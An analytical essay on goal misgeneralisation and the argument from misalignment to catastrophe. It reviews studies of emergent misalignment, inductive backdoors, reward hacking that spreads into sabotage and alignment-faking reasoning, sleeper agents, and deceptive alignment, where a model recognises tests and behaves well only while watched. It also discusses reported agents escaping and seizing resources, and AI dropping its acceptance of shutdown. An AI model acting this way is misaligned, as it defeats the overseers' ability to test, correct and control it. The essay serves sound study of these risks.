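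One control experiment makes it unlikely that the code alone caused the misalignment. The researchers kept the same insecure code but had the user ask for it explicitly, for a class on computer security. Models trained on this version showed almost no misalignment outside coding. Providing insecure code is helpful when a teacher requests it and malicious when the user doesn't suspect it, and the models' behaviour outside coding changed with that difference. A model that had learned nothing about people's intentions could hardly have responded to it, so in this case learning more made the broad mistake possible.

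The effect varies considerably between models. An open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, while a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50%. The eight questions were chosen because they brought out striking answers, so none of these figures estimates how the models would behave in everyday use.

Training favours the broad rule even though the narrow one fits equally well, apparently because the broad one is easier to learn. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn the narrow rule if they added a penalty for changing its answers outside the area of the harmful training data. The model then gave bad answers in that area and normal ones elsewhere. But the broad solution was more efficient, achieving a lower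 loss, and it held up better when the researchers disturbed the model's internal activity. Similarly, the two-weight classifier learned colour because a small change to that weight reduced the loss the most. These models seem to have a large, easily adjusted feature for being malicious in general, but not one for being malicious about a single subject.

Other work has located something like that feature. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports patterns of activity in GPT-4o that correspond to kinds of character. One of them, called a toxic persona, controlled the misalignment most strongly. Nadaf prevented the misalignment by removing a few such directions. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning selected something the model already had, since the directions came from the model's existing distinction between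 reckless and careful speakers.

Emergent misalignment doesn't pass Cotra's test either. The models did what the training rewarded, and the surprising behavior appeared outside the training tasks. According to Soligo and colleagues, experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the result.

### Old names for birds

The concept a model selects can be a historical period rather than a bad character. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a short list of bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The examples were harmless and concerned only birds. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to birds, the model behaved in about 60% of cases as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on modern bird names didn't have this effect.

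Whether this is a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted. "Use the old names for birds" fits every example, and so does "answer as someone from the nineteenth century would". The second is arguably the more natural explanation of the data, because in the text the model learned from, people who consistently used those names mostly lived then, and hardly anyone uses modern speech for everything except birds. Adding a few modern answers about inventions to the examples would separate the two rules, but adding more bird names would not.

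In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner's music. Each fact is harmless and none identifies him by itself, so someone checking the examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The model put the facts together, took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

A third experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which the same kind of robot is a killer in the first and a protector in the second. The researchers trained a model only on the good robot's goals. When they told it the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the killer's goals. The training examples contained neither the date nor the bad behaviour. The model had inferred the killer's goals from what it had already learned about the films.

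Pretraining makes the intended concept easier to find, but it also lets a model learn other rules that a simpler system couldn't represent. A strawberry classifier with no concept of a greengrocer could not have learned "whatever this greengrocer puts in green punnets", but a model that has read most of what people have written can learn that and many other rules that would never occur to its trainers. These experiments were designed to find strange cases, and they don't show how often a model learns such a rule instead of the intended concept when trainers state plainly what they want.

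### From cheating on tests to sabotage

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same spread in more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such cheats. One cheat was to make a program exit with a "success" signal before any test could fail.

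The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, its scores got worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although it had not been trained to misbehave in those other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

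Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. The training seems to have taught it a rule that covered chats but left its behavior as an agent unspecified.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. This is a form of inoculation prompting, and it resembles the request for insecure code for a class, where context also made a large difference. Most of the harm apparently came from the link between cheating and being the sort of character that cheats. The researchers supplied the knowledge of the cheats and picked the vulnerable tasks, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary development. It does show that misalignment can spread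 from cheating without anyone writing malicious examples.

### Good behaviour that spreads

If a model generalises from narrow bad behaviour to a bad character, narrow good behaviour may generalise in the same way. An early case is InstructGPT, the model that gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, trained it almost entirely on English instructions. It also learned to follow instructions in other languages and to answer questions about code, though both were rare in the training data. But it sometimes answered in English when the question was in another language. It had apparently learned something broader than "follow English instructions" and somewhat different from what a person would have meant.

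Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in their misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples, far fewer than the 6,000 Betley and colleagues used to produce the problem. This makes sense if the models still had their ordinary character and the retraining selected it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence which characters a model has available. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems. Adding text about badly behaved systems made the models behave worse, while adding text about well-behaved ones reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened both effects but didn't remove them. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the score is based on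 their choices in hypothetical scenarios, so it is unclear how much the same text would change the behaviour of a large model working as an agent.

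## The argument from misgeneralisation to catastrophe

A classifier that calls a red ball a strawberry is no danger to anyone. Yudkowsky and others nevertheless think that the same kind of mistake, in a highly capable system, could end in catastrophe. Getting from one to the other takes several steps, and critics disagree about which of them fails. We can write the argument as five premises:

1. Training leaves a system's goal underdetermined.
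2. The goal that the system learns differs from the one its trainers intended.
3. A powerful system has to act in conditions that no safe training can reproduce.
4. In those conditions, its skills carry over better than its goals do.
5. A powerful system that pursues the wrong goal does great harm.

If all five are true, people who build such systems with present methods should expect great harm. MIRI's *The Problem*, last edited in December 2025, is the institute's current statement of this view. It adds that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that systems able to carry out long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments step in soon. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes a similar case in more technical terms and gives no such figure.

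Small doubts about each premise add up. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. At 70% each, it is 17%. Someone relying on this argument alone would have to be about 98% sure of each premise to be more than 90% sure of the conclusion. MIRI does see other routes to the conclusion, since it also thinks nobody knows how to choose a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue.

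### Training leaves the goal underdetermined

The thousand pictures from the shop show this for a classifier, and the maze agents show it for a system that acts. In their published chat, Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss a human case, in which parents punish a child for stealing. The punishment fits both "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and if the parents catch every theft, no punishment can distinguish between the two rules. Alexander takes Yudkowsky's worry to be that an AI will learn the second rule and steal once nobody can punish it. But most children seem to learn at least some of the first rule, so Alexander asks why an AI wouldn't.

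Alexander suggests one way this could happen without any special instinct. A five-year-old may try both rules but is bad at avoiding getting caught, so only "never steal" works. The child keeps that rule and never tests it again. Something similar happened to the two-weight classifier, which stopped learning about shape once colour worked. If Alexander is right, training a system while it is still too clumsy to avoid getting caught could favour the rule people want.

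Yudkowsky thinks children rely on a good deal of innate machinery. He compares them to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold doesn't contain the instructions for a coat, and an animal of another species might not grow one. As evidence, he mentions that people are better at a logic puzzle when it is about catching cheats than when the same puzzle is about letters and numbers.

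Alexander then asks whether engineers could copy whatever structure the brain has. Yudkowsky starts from the size of the genome, which has 3 billion base pairs of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. If 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain, evolution has fit the brain's innate wiring into about 7.5 megabytes. But gradient descent adjusts an enormous number of weights directly, and he doesn't expect anything trained that way to turn out like a person who had a childhood.

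Both men accept that the punishments are consistent with more than one lesson. This is true for every learner, including the children who turn out fine, so by itself it gives little reason to expect disaster. The two men disagree about inductive bias, which is the difficult question.

### Whether the learned goal is the wrong one

MIRI argues that training tends to produce "unpredictable proxies of the training targets", which stop matching those targets as the system becomes more intelligent. Its main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through itself and its relatives. People instead came to want other things, including sweet and fatty food. Sweetness and fat were good signs of nourishment when the sweetest thing around was ripe fruit, but they became less reliable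 once people invented foods such as ice cream.

In the strawberry example, nourishment is the intended concept and sweetness is the proxy feature. The ancestral environment is the training distribution, and the move to supermarkets is the distribution shift. The analogy also illustrates that knowing about a goal is different from pursuing it. Soares points out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that people who learn about genetic fitness don't start eating and having sex for its sake, but invent condoms instead.

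Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave the best-known objection in 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution selected genomes, which lay out a brain and its reward system, and each brain then does its own learning. Someone who likes ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding. On this view, modern people are new agents that trained in a world containing ice cream, with a reward system that responds to it, rather than agents that finished training on the savannah and then misapplied an old goal. The equivalent would be training a new fetching robot in a room full of red balls and giving it +1 for every ball. Its trainers could avoid that by not rewarding it for balls.

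This correction seems right, and it removes the neat match between ice cream and the red ball, but it doesn't remove the whole problem. The human reward system is a poor stand-in for fitness, and the scores that developers use are a poor stand-in for what they want, so Pope's version of the analogy has the same problem as the labeller who accepts plastic strawberries. MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. It claims only that both find simple solutions that are just good enough and then build on them, and that an exact and simple training target doesn't generally produce a mind that aims at it.

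Yudkowsky's own remarks about the genome also weaken the analogy. If gradient descent is so unlike evolution that well-behaved children are little evidence about AI, then people's taste for ice cream should be little evidence too. One could reply that a decent morality requires particular mechanisms, while any crude search produces proxies, but that claim needs its own argument. The review essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also argues that evolution is a poor comparison, and it offers a different analogy that gives reasons for both reassurance and concern. Evolution is a single case that differs from AI training in many ways, so it can show that a search for one thing may produce minds that want another, but not how often this happens.

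Paul Christiano proposed animal breeding as a closer comparison than evolution in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Unlike evolution, breeders choose what they select for and can change course when they dislike the result. Christiano thinks humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite plausibly have those traits across the whole present range of human ability. If the friendliest and most careful of them ran the breeding programme, it might not break down until far beyond that range.

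Breeders can select only for what they see. A dog that has never bitten anyone may be fond of people, or may never have been hungry enough to bite. MIRI gives the example of a tiger trained not to eat its keeper. The tiger has learned that certain acts have certain results, which isn't the same as caring whether the keeper lives. A slightly cleverer tiger could work out that killing the keeper would end the whipping. Breeders have also always been cleverer than their animals, and have had many generations to get rid of the ones that bit.

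Still, the breeding comparison shifts the disagreement to how capable the systems will be when the breeding fails, and whether they could have helped solve the problem before then. Soares concedes that people who can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training have a better chance than natural selection did, and Christiano expects the breeding to fail eventually.

#### Counting goals

MIRI also argues that most of the goals a superintelligent system could have would be very bad for people. It warns against treating good and bad outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows the details, which would be like giving yourself a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose.

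The strawberry classifier shows the problem with getting a probability from such a count. With k yes-or-no properties, there are 2^k possible combinations. The pictures from the shop cover only two of these, so 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit the pictures, and only one of those rules is the intended one.

| Properties on the list | Rules that fit | Intended rule's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (colour, kind) | 4 | 1 in 4 |
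| 3 | 64 | 1 in 64 |
| 4 | 16,384 | 1 in 16,384 |
| 5 | about 1.07 billion | 1 in 1.07 billion |

The network, the pictures and the training are the same in the first row and the last. The only difference is that somebody has thought of three more properties to list. The share can't be the chance that training finds the intended rule, because that chance doesn't depend on how many properties people list.

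*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the essay that doubted whether networks have a separate slot for a goal, similarly objects that far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. Anyone who predicted what networks learn by counting functions would therefore have to predict that they never generalise, but they do.

A defender can reply that rules that are simple for a network to represent deserve more weight than others, and that many unwanted goals are simple. For example, "red" is simpler than "strawberry". This is a better argument, but it depends on a claim about inductive bias rather than on counting. People can test that claim, and the results are mixed. The maze agents fell into a few recognisable patterns, many of them unintended, while pretrained language models often learn the concept their trainers had in mind. MIRI's lottery comparison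 also depends on more than counting. We know that a ticket will probably lose because we know how the draw works, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about how training selects goals.

#### The models of today

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want, he would find it a close call and would probably pick Claude. He also writes that some issues remain and that he is still very worried about future systems.

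This is one person's judgement, and Anthropic makes the model. But that person takes the danger seriously, and the judgement fits the finding that a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour in misaligned models. So the claim that the learned goal always differs in ways that matter looks too strong for the models of 2025. MIRI replies that good answers are weak evidence about goals, because a system can pass an ethics test without having human values and can behave obediently whenever that is convenient. Saying more requires some view of what happens when conditions change.

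### Conditions that safe training can't reproduce

Yudkowsky doesn't think that training always fails. In the chat with Alexander, he describes what would have to be true for people to train a generally intelligent system to play Minecraft and "possibly get away with" it:

- They can do a great deal of training in an environment that exactly matches the one where they will use the system.
- Nothing the system does during training can kill its operators or break anything outside.
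- The environment doesn't change over time.
- The training score captures everything they want.
- The system doesn't go beyond human-level general intelligence.

Under these conditions, Yudkowsky expects continued training to remove any errors that appear. The red-detector nearly meets all the conditions as long as it is used only in the greengrocer's shop. Yudkowsky thinks the difficulty is that no known task that would protect the world from other people's dangerous AI can be reduced to a form that meets these conditions.

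That is a very demanding kind of task. Translating a letter or fixing a program comes much closer to his list, and developers can keep retraining a system on the cases that come up in use. If every new condition were only slightly different from the last, and every mistake were small enough to fix, they could extend the training distribution a bit at a time. The premise holds only if there is at least one condition that people can't approach gradually.

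*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024) argues that the work developers want AI to do leads to that condition. It assumes they will want AI that can do novel science, and argues that the capabilities this requires, together with the imprecision of training on behaviour alone, lead to goal-directed systems with the wrong goals. It acknowledges that the systems of 2024 didn't seem dangerously capable or goal-directed.

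MIRI points to a more specific condition, a real opportunity to take power. Giving someone power in a board game while they know you are watching doesn't show whether they would abuse high office. Trainers can't let a powerful system practise on a real chance to take control and then correct its mistakes, the way they can bring a robot a new kind of fruit every week. More ordinary tests don't help either, because, like more pictures from the shop, they put no limit on how often the system fails in a situation they never included.

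#### A robot that knows it is in training

Testing can also fail if the system can recognise a test. In the last part of his strawberry-picking story, Alexander imagines that the robot still wants to throw red things at bright lights, but is now clever enough to know that its trainers will change it if they find out. So it puts strawberries in the bucket during training, and starts throwing noses at streetlights once it has been released. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

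To do this, the robot needs a goal that extends beyond the training session, an understanding of training, and the ability to plan around it. The classifier had none of these. Showing it a red ball was enough to fix the classifier, but the same remedy can't expose a system that has all three, because that system knows the ball is part of a test.

How much the tests are still worth depends on how reliably the system recognises them. Suppose that a deceptive system misbehaves every time it takes a test for the real thing, and that its mistakes are independent of each other. If it recognises each test with probability r, it passes all n tests with probability rⁿ:

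| Share of tests it recognises | Passes 100 tests | Passes 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | practically never |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

A large set of tests becomes worthless only if a deceptive system can recognise nearly all of them. A sincere system always passes, so a clean record on 1,000 tests is strong evidence against a deceiver that recognises 99% of them, but only slight evidence against one that recognises 99.9%.

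The assumption about misbehaviour is optimistic. A patient system could behave well whenever it had the slightest doubt that an opportunity to misbehave was real, and it would then pass every test. It would also keep behaving well in use for as long as people could keep it in doubt, which would have some value. MIRI thinks that behaving well until a real opportunity arises is an obvious enough strategy that any superintelligent system would find it.

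There is some evidence for separate steps in the argument. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024, in which a model that had received secret instructions during training hid them during evaluation. The researchers planted the instructions deliberately, so the work shows that a model can hide a goal, but not that ordinary training gives it one to hide. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported that the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. This makes good test results somewhat weaker evidence than they were, but it isn't evidence of a hidden goal, because a model can notice a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise.

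### Whether skills carry over better than goals

Soares considers this among the most central technical problems in alignment. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its systems in many games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let certain characters switch them off and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system starts to do well in fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its skills carry over to these fields, but its good behaviour doesn't. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

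His reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as counting apples and counting pebbles both teach arithmetic. A system that has learned some of these lessons tends to learn the rest. But accurate thinking works equally well for almost any goal, and nothing comparable moves a system's goal towards what people want.

If the fetching robot mispredicts how a ball will roll, the ball gets away, which shows that the prediction was wrong. But if pursuing the ball is the wrong goal, nothing in the room will show that. Only the trainers' reward could, and it may be missing or mistaken once the robot is in use.

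Soares adds that growing skill may undo earlier training. A system that has learned to accept being switched off may come to see that it can't achieve anything once it is off. Accepting shutdown is then a habit that gets in the way of its goal, and he expects the system to drop the habit.

This last step depends on why the system accepts being switched off. If acceptance is only a loose habit in a system that aims at something else, Soares may well be right. If accepting correction is part of what the system aims at, better reasoning should make it better at accepting correction. Soares assumes the first case without showing that training can't produce the second.

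The game experiments can't show whether skills usually carry over to new situations better than goals do, even though the CoinRun agent kept its skill at jumping and stopped going for the coin. Researchers count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent kept its skill, so their examples leave out cases in which it lost the skill as well.

There is also a case for the opposite order. Judging whether something is good is usually easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a good strawberry, but few could grow one. Nearly every page a language model trains on reflects human values, but the model can't learn to run a laboratory from reading alone. So a system might understand fairly well what people want long before it could do anything dramatic. The essay *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out both cases and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision.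 Its author, who ends up mostly pessimistic, thinks the answer depends partly on how much the AI works and learns by itself and how much people supervise it.

It seems most useful to view the argument in terms of feedback. A system's goals and skills both receive feedback while people keep checking and correcting it, but only its skills do when it learns from the world by itself.

Soares is unusually open about how hard his view is to test. He doesn't count good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late, which he admits is inconvenient. Things that could change his mind include a real technical understanding of intelligence and seeing systems pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet describe the thresholds.

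AI has passed some remarkable milestones since then. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, notes that an internal OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Nothing like the OpenMind story followed. This seems to be some evidence against a sudden break, although Soares meant skills that let a system reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees don't, and solving a problem about fluid equations isn't that kind of skill.

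### From a wrong goal to great harm

The red-fetching robot is a small example of how a wrong goal does more harm when the system pursuing it is more skilled. But a robot that brings you too many balls is only a nuisance, so MIRI has to explain why a much more capable system would threaten people who have nothing to do with its goal.

MIRI's explanation is that nearly every goal is easier to reach with more resources, more control and no interference. The chess program Stockfish captures its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, not because it hates them. A superintelligent system with a goal unrelated to people would similarly have reasons to use the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. It could do this without malice, and MIRI compares it to the way builders treat the crabgrass on a construction site.

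Some people hope that such a system would trade with us instead, because in economics even a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this holds only while the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking. For example, people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, criticises writers on AI extinction for spending tens of thousands of words on how a superintelligence might come to have the wrong goals, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it would kill everyone. Kaveh accepts that machines could surpass the best humans at nearly everything, but argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time. Preparing an attack everywhere at once would also take a long time, and somebody would notice.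 Kaveh denies that the physical world is like chess, where you can be sure the stronger player will win without knowing how.

MIRI partly agrees. It imagines a system equivalent to a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about two hundred years of thinking each week. But it says technology wouldn't advance 10,000 times as fast, just as a car that was a hundred times faster wouldn't let you do your shopping a hundred times faster. It expects the system to get around this partly by working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments. It also expects the system to plan carefully so that it needs fewer experiments, and to hide its intentions until it is ready.

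Neither side offers an estimate that could settle how long any of this would take. Kaveh's objection is strong against confident predictions of extinction within a few years, but weaker against the premise here, which requires only great harm. A system could do much of that harm through computer networks, without transporting anything.

In a passage that Alexander quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that the argument treats intelligence as a quantity of power that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

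Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will level off just below human ability. He adds that, across generations, models that are better at translation are also better at sonnets and forecasting, often without specific training in each. Pinker's past doubts about what the next models could do have held up poorly, and Alexander's answer to the complaint about quantity is convincing. But it doesn't address the need for experiments, which Kaveh also raises. A more intelligent system needs fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

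Events in 2026 provide some evidence that AI agents go after resources nobody meant them to have. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, published in September, a year after Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, and that by July some were hacking other companies. They also describe a similar incident at Anthropic, in which an agent manipulated people. They cite the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of swarms of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and to get resources and internet access.

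Yudkowsky and his co-authors have a stake in how people read these events, but the companies themselves disclosed incidents. As MIRI's argument predicts, agents sought access and resources as a means to something else. The incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. An agent that cheats on a task may have learned exactly what its reward encouraged, in which case the reward was badly written and the agent didn't misgeneralise. People also found out and responded, which MIRI argues they couldn't do with a much more capable system.

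### Strange motives that stay safe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith denies that catastrophe follows from trained systems having somewhat alien motives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), a critique of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he argues that such systems can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He wrote the essay before he joined Anthropic, and in a later talk about it he said that he was speaking only for himself.

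A strawberry classifier that only detects red has the wrong concept, but whether it is good enough depends on which objects it is shown and how much harm its mistakes do. There may be a photograph of random-looking dots that it would rate as the best strawberry in the world, but this doesn't matter if nobody ever shows it such a photograph. A rule that accepts only red strawberries is also wrong, but its only mistake is to reject some unripe ones.

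Likewise, a powerful AI might have odd motives in many respects and still reliably refuse to seize power. Its makers would need it to do as they ask and not go rogue in the situations it actually encounters, but they wouldn't need its motives to be so good that they'd be happy for it to rule the world.

In an earlier essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls situations where an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs", and describes four steps for dealing with them. People first make sure the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, where going rogue isn't a real option. They then make sure it isn't just pretending to be aligned on those inputs. Next, they study how its behaviour carries over from one kind of safe input to another, until they are justifiably confident that its good behaviour will carry over to dangerous inputs. Finally, they give it instructions that rule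 out going rogue.

This is a much easier target than a perfect copy of human values, and it greatly weakens the claim that nearly all possible goals are bad. A system can have a strange goal without being willing to take over the world to achieve it. MIRI would reply that a persistent, highly capable system treats people's instructions as obstacles wherever they conflict with what it wants, so even a small oddity in its goals becomes dangerous once the system is strong enough. That is true of a system that pursues a single goal as far as it can, but it is less clear for one with many limited motives, including a firm dislike of deceiving or overpowering people. Nobody has shown that training must produce the first kind.

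But Carlsmith's plan still requires a step from safe inputs to dangerous ones, so it has the same difficulty as testing, because researchers have to predict what the system will do in a situation they can't safely stage. MIRI can also imagine a theory that would connect a system's behaviour in training with its behaviour when it has real power, but it thinks the field is nowhere near having one and that the final test of such a theory could happen only once. Carlsmith hopes that people can learn enough from the many shifts that are safe to stage, perhaps with a lot of help from AI systems not yet strong enough to be dangerous.
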